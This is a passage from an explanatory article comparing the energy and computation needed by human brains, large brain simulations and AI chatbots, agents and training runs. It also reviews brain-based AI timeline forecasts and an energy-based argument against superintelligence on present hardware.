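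All of these figures cover only the arithmetic of updating neurons. The top row omits synapses. If each neuron fires once per second, synapses receive 8 × 10¹⁴ signals per second, and even one addition per signal would raise the total by more than half. If the program updated every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a signal had arrived, it would need at least 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 6,000 times the computation needed for the neurons.

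Memory is often harder to provide than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one modern GPU can provide, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what that GPU holds. Moving data between chips is also a growing bottleneck. Every two years, peak computing speed has tripled while bandwidth between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Carlsmith (2020) recounts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that Izhikevich's brain simulation regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step because storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes.

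Emulating a particular brain would also require scanning it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that having people correct the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software has since cut the cost of correction sharply. Researchers would then have to fit the model to recordings of neural activity, and there are no reliable general estimates of what that would cost.

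### What simulations have used

Several teams have run simulations at or near the scale of a human brain. The power figures below are for the machines at full load and were not measured during the simulations.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 | not reported |
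| Human brain, 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 | 3.5 MW, if each GPU drew 250 W |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | up to 32 | 30 MW |
| Human brain, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported | 34 MW, by share of nodes |

The 2024 simulation by Lu and colleagues used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are about as simple as Izhikevich's. Even with perfect scaling, it would need 65 to 119 times as much hardware to run in real time, and would therefore draw roughly 230 to 420 MW. The emulation table gives 52 kW for a simple model on a 2015 GPU, thousands of times less. Some of the gap comes from the simulation's more elaborate synapses and its firing rates of 7 to 30 spikes per second, well above what a real brain has the energy to sustain. Much of the rest is probably energy used for memory and communication.

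In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that ranked first in the June 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). The simulation sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only 1.1% of those nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Tom's Hardware gives the whole machine's power as 42 MW. If the nodes drew their share of that, each useful FLOP took about 1.4 nJ, some 35 times Sandberg's figure for a GPU made a decade earlier.

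Feng and colleagues designed their program to reduce these demands. It bundles spikes into larger messages and uses the natural delay before a spike arrives to send it early. It can also regenerate synapses from random seeds instead of storing them, which cut memory use to 22% of the original in a smaller test. But regeneration works only for synapses that were randomly assigned and never change. An emulation of a particular person would have to store the connections mapped from that person's brain and update them as it learned.

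The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, is much smaller but far more detailed. It models each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments, and GeekWire (2025) reports that one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate. Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku Named World's Fastest* (2020) puts the machine's full power at about 30 MW, so running the simulation in real time would take roughly 960 MW.

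If power scales with the number of neurons, simulating a human brain in the same detail would take about 9 TW. That is close to the 10 TW that Krauss gave without a derivation, so his figure is about right for the specific task of simulating a whole human brain in fine biophysical detail on a 2020 supercomputer. Scaling by neurons probably overstates the power needed, because about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are very small. Simulating the cortex alone would take about 1.7 TW.

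Most of those terawatts are needed because the simulation is poorly suited to the computer. Feng and colleagues cite a speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse run, under 2% of Fugaku's benchmark speed. Scaled up from that speed, the human version would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twice the highest figure in the emulation table. Hardware that could do this work at 10¹³ FLOP per joule would use around 220 MW.

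### How much detail is enough

Nobody knows which of these models, if any, would reproduce what a human brain does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the detail required. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the lowest estimate would require 100 W and the highest 10¹⁷ W, more than half the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

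Running a simulation at full scale does little to settle the matter. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse cortex, told GeekWire that being able to run such a model does not make it complete or accurate. The mouse model leaves out plasticity (the changes in connections that underlie learning) and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave). The LineShine model also lacks plasticity. Lu and colleagues tested theirs against brain scans, and its activity correlated at 0.75 with the real signal across the cortex. But they had tuned the model to match such scans, and a scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so models with quite different neurons might do as well.

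Some evidence suggests that moderately detailed models can reproduce much of what neurons and circuits do. Two to five compartments per neuron may capture many of the interactions between a neuron's body and its branches, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain have predicted how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. The fly results cover only individual behaviours, in a brain of about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose experiments on worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out how much detail is necessary. In these animals, researchers can map the connections, record much of the activity and then disturb particular neurons to see whether the model responds as the animal does.

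## Evidence from AI systems and forecasts since 2016

### Sandberg's case for cheaper machines

Brain simulations use a lot of energy partly because they reproduce the activity of billions of neurons. Sandberg thought an AI designed from scratch could skip most of that work. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, he called it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task.

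Some of the savings Sandberg expected come from ordinary engineering. Designers can leave out detail, as Izhikevich's neuron model does for a roughly 90-fold saving. They can also build chips for one kind of work, since general-purpose processors are inefficient at fixed calculations. A GPU, for example, applies the same step to many numbers at once. Sandberg credited such hardware with a factor of 10 to 100. If both savings applied in full, they would reduce the energy by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

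Sandberg gave more weight to the level at which a machine does a task. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. He had no doubt that someone could wire neurons together to sort quickly, but human thought works at a higher and more general level, where it represents each item redundantly and takes seconds for each action. An hour of thought at 20 W uses 72,000 J. Sorting the list takes about 10,000 comparisons. If each comparison takes ten operations at 1.1 nJ each, the computer uses about 10⁻⁴ J, some 650 million times less than the person.

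Computers can also do some useful calculations that neurons cannot easily do. Inverting a matrix, one way to find the best connection strengths for an artificial network, requires information from the whole network at once, whereas a synapse has only the signals that reach it. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all. An artificial system can run it directly on suitable hardware. Sandberg considered it biologically unrealistic, though brains may approximate it.

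Sandberg's examples of fast learning were narrower. A neural network could learn to recognise objects in a week, many months faster than a baby. Another program took 85 minutes to learn to complete analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text, years faster than a child. Sandberg called these "small domains". The first system labelled photographs and the second compared words, and neither could converse or handle objects. Fast learning can also use a lot of energy. A 250 W GPU running for a week uses 42 kWh, enough to power a 20 W brain for 88 days.

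### The energy of an answer

Chatbots now do work that is much closer to general thought than sorting is, and they often use less energy than a person would. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh; 1 Wh is 3,600 J). A 20 W brain uses that much in 43 seconds. The figure includes the AI chips, their host computers, idle machines held in reserve, and cooling. It excludes training, outside networks and users' own devices. Google also reported that energy use per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so a year earlier the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh, which a brain uses in 24 minutes.

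A median is a poor guide to total energy use, because a few demanding requests use most of the energy. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the top 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. Some prompts also triggered further calls to the model that the user never sees. Together, these effects made the total about 3.4 times the typical figure multiplied by the number of prompts. If the same factor held for Gemini, the average prompt would use about 0.8 Wh, roughly what the brain uses in two and a half minutes.

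The table uses reference values from Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates from 13 sources.

| Task | Energy | Running time of a 20 W brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 6 hours |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days |

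The reasoning figure covers models that work through a problem at length before answering, and estimates for these range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists a benchmark measurement of about 21 Wh for one such model, DeepSeek-R1. The agent figures are the least certain. No provider has published measurements for its agents, so these figures are based on two people's usage logs and assumed values for the energy used per unit of text.

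If 150 Wh is about right, an agent uses less energy than a programmer's brain on any task that would take the programmer more than 7.5 hours. Agents can now often finish software tasks of that length, though the logged tasks may have been shorter. A person's whole body uses roughly 100 W, so the agent uses less energy than the programmer's whole body on any task that would take the programmer more than 1.5 hours.

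A chatbot can use less energy than a human brain to write a reply because it performs fewer operations. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says that a free chatbot performs about 10¹⁴ calculations to answer a 100-word message. The answer takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. If a person types a 200-word reply in five minutes, the brain uses 1.7 Wh and, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The chatbot therefore performs 3,000 times fewer operations but uses about 1,000 times more energy on each, so it uses about a third as much energy overall. The comparison is a little unfair to the brain, which is also seeing, moving the fingers and keeping the body alive.

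Sandberg had this kind of saving in mind, and it explains how brains can be more efficient per operation and still lose on some tasks. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that the brain performs 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more operations per joule than AI hardware achieves in sustained use. His estimate depends on the brain performing 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

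### The energy of learning

Brains use far less energy to learn than AI systems do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Each chip draws up to 700 W. Other computing equipment roughly doubles that, cooling and power conversion add another 20%, and the average draw is about three-quarters of the peak, which brings the total to about 310 GWh. A 20 W brain uses 3.5 MWh in its first twenty years, so training Grok 4 took about as much energy as 89,000 brains use in that time. The estimate relies on vague public statements from xAI, but even if it were ten times too high, the training run would still have used as much energy as thousands of brains.

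The final training run also uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at three AI companies, and much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. If the same was true at xAI, developing Grok 4 took at least 1.2 TWh, or about 350,000 brains' worth.

However, a company can train a model once and run many copies, while every person has to learn separately. Spread over a trillion answers, the 310 GWh of training energy comes to 0.31 Wh each, about as much as generating a short answer uses. ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day in December 2024, and at that rate a trillion would take less than three years. Spread over only a billion answers, training would add 310 Wh to each and the brain would use far less energy per answer, so the energy advantage of chatbots depends on very heavy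 use.

Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, emphasise that brains keep learning and adapting throughout life on orders of magnitude less energy. They suggest that part of the explanation may lie in useful background activity during rest, since the brain's energy use hardly changes between rest and work. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points to a difference in hardware: conventional computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. (Twenty years of brain energy also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain a structure that makes learning easier.)

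Brains have also had the advantage in physical tasks. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* repeats an old observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines find many tasks hard that people find easy, and gives driving to work as an example. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so driving no longer marks a limit on what machines can do. But no current system comes close to matching the full range of a person's physical skills on 20 W.

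Even training takes far less power than the 10 TW that Krauss thought a single thinking computer would need. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the largest site operating in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of computing power capacity. Colossus 2, the largest until recently, has 946 MW. Krauss's computer would need about 9,600 times New Carlisle's capacity. Ostrovsky estimates the power of all the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, and Epoch AI projects that the largest single training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

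### Carlsmith's four methods

The rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second in these comparisons comes from Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing would be enough to match the brain.

The mechanistic method estimates how many FLOP/s it takes to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Carlsmith considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and gave this method the most weight.

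The functional method takes the computation that software needs for a task it already does well and scales it up to the whole brain. For example, Eric Drexler estimated that a speech recognition system needs 10⁹ FLOP/s to do a job that occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. His estimate based on translation was 10¹³ FLOP/s. Nobody knows exactly what share of the brain a task uses, or whether the software does everything that part of the brain does, and Carlsmith did not check these figures. Both are lower than Carlsmith's own best guess, which fits Sandberg's view that software can do a brain's job with fewer steps.

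The communication method is based on the signals that travel between neurons. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested estimates of 10 bits per spike and about 10⁹ bytes per second of long-distance traffic. Carlsmith mentioned this approach mainly to encourage further work.

The limit method is closest to Sandberg's. It starts from the brain's maximum of 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so a computer with the brain's power and temperature could perform at most 9 × 10²⁰ such FLOPs per second. Existing multiplier circuits erase about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to around 10¹⁹.

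These limits apply to computers, and Carlsmith noted that they do not automatically limit what it takes to match a brain. He compared the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one. If the old bridge is brick and each brick takes a pound of mortar, 100,000 pounds of mortar means that 100,000 bricks are enough. If the old bridge is steel, the number of bricks can't be worked out from the mortar. Similarly, a brain might do something with one erasure that takes a computer many FLOPs to copy. Factoring a number into two primes needs no erasures in principle but can take an enormous number of FLOPs.

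The method therefore also assumes that a useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to capture such a step. Kaplan and Riedel thought both assumptions were probably true. Carlsmith thought the better evidence was how much energy the brain's parts use, an argument that hardly relies on Landauer's principle. A molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules per second, so this would put the requirement below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

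In Carlsmith's personal judgement, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough and more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. He warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. He also distinguished the computation needed to run a system from the computation needed to create it. For example, one image classifier needed 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but 10¹⁹ to train.

### From brains to dates

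Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this the most mechanistically rigorous approach to the question.

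Ajeya Cotra's simplest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI was 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain multiplied by the billion seconds in about 30 years of life. Her highest estimate was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For estimates between the two, she assumed a neural network of roughly the brain's scale and extrapolated how much training it would need. She then projected hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, and gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Recent frontier training runs use around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times her figure for a human lifetime.

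Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that brains and AI systems use resources so differently that nothing can be predicted from their using equal amounts. He argued that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to appear as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Sandberg had used much the same premise against Krauss. If that premise means the brain's energy use cannot show that AI is far off, it also means the brain's processing rate cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive.

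Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued Cotra's framework mainly as a rough upper bound on how long AI would take. Part of the objection doesn't apply to this more modest use of the numbers. A brain shows that a certain amount of computation can be enough for intelligence, but not how much an engineer without the brain's design will need.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's efficiency is poor evidence that AI is distant. He compared brains to birds. Engineers in 1903 could not match the intricacy or efficiency of birds, but they could build aeroplanes because engines had become powerful enough for their weight to make a crude, wasteful design fly. Evolution favours efficiency whether or not a wasteful alternative is possible, so the brain's efficiency is not evidence that intelligence requires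 it. The analogy assumes that computing power plays the role of the engine. This was a guess in 2021, but it looks better now that chatbots can do so much on hardware far less efficient than neurons.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed Cotra's report in 2022, looked back at it in 2026 and blamed its estimate of algorithmic progress for the late date it forecast. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, a 4- to 8-fold saving over six years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates progress at about 3.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold over six years. On Alexander's account, the assumption about algorithms contributed more to the error than the brain figures did.

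Most newer forecasts don't use brain comparisons. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" uses the measured relationship between a model's training computation and its performance, and as of March 2026 its median date for transformative AI was about 2033. Another method measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people, and tracks the length at which AI agents succeed 50% of the time. Between 2019 and 2025 that length doubled every seven months.

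Energy still matters to these forecasts because it affects how fast computing power can grow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as depending on computing power for experiments, so a shortage of computing power also slows algorithmic progress. In its illustrative scenario, a slowdown in computing growth delays the arrival of agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time, from 2029 to 2033. An electricity shortage could cause such a delay regardless of how much energy the brain uses.

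### An energy equation for superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan make the fullest case that energy rules out superintelligence on present hardware. They estimate its power use with one equation:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the brain's power, which they put at 12 W. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of people the system must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

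They took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kW, which they scaled up to 2.7 GW for a human brain and reported as 9 × 10⁸ times the power of a real one. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiplied by that too and got 2.7 × 10¹³. The first ratio is wrong, since 2.7 GW divided by a real brain's 12 W is 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting it makes their results four times smaller, which is too small a change to make superintelligence feasible by their estimates. Their published figure for surpassing one person is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. For surpassing all 8 billion people it is 7.8 × 10²⁴ W, about 2% of the Sun's output.

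The equation depends on the assumption behind f. Stiefel and Coggan agree that an AI need not copy the brain's structure but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, with at most a thousandfold reduction for leaving out biological detail. Yet they measured that amount by the computation needed to simulate neurons, most of which is simulation overhead. They also reject success at writing or chess as evidence, because such tasks lack the agency and adaptability of human thought.

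That refusal is partly fair, and the energy figures give some support for it, since a day of semi-autonomous agent work uses far more energy than a short answer. But 2,150 Wh over an eight-hour day averages only 270 W. If matching a whole person took a million times more power, that would be 270 MW, about a quarter of New Carlisle's capacity. Without s, the published equation gives 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W per person, more than a trillion times what the agents use.

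The argument is stronger if one drops the simulation but keeps the group. Sharma assumes that AI hardware achieves 10¹² FLOP per joule after losses to memory, networks and cooling. The table combines this figure with two of Carlsmith's and keeps s at 3.

| Power to match one brain | Brains to match | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W (Stiefel and Coggan) | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W (Stiefel and Coggan) | 1 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W |
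| 1 kW (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 8 billion | 24 TW |
| 1 kW (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 10,000 | 30 MW |
| 1 GW (10²¹ FLOP/s) | 10,000 | 30 TW |
| 1 GW (10²¹ FLOP/s) | 1 | 3 GW |

At 1 kW per brain, surpassing all of humanity would take 24 TW, more than the 20 TW of primary energy that people now use. A superintelligence that had to outdo 8 billion brains would therefore be out of reach on today's hardware. But Stiefel and Coggan say that a group's ability does not grow in proportion to its size, and most of those brains are occupied with separate lives. A system equal to 30,000 experts working together could be extremely powerful and would need 30 MW. Energy would rule out that system too if matching each brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s, the higher of Carlsmith's two figures.
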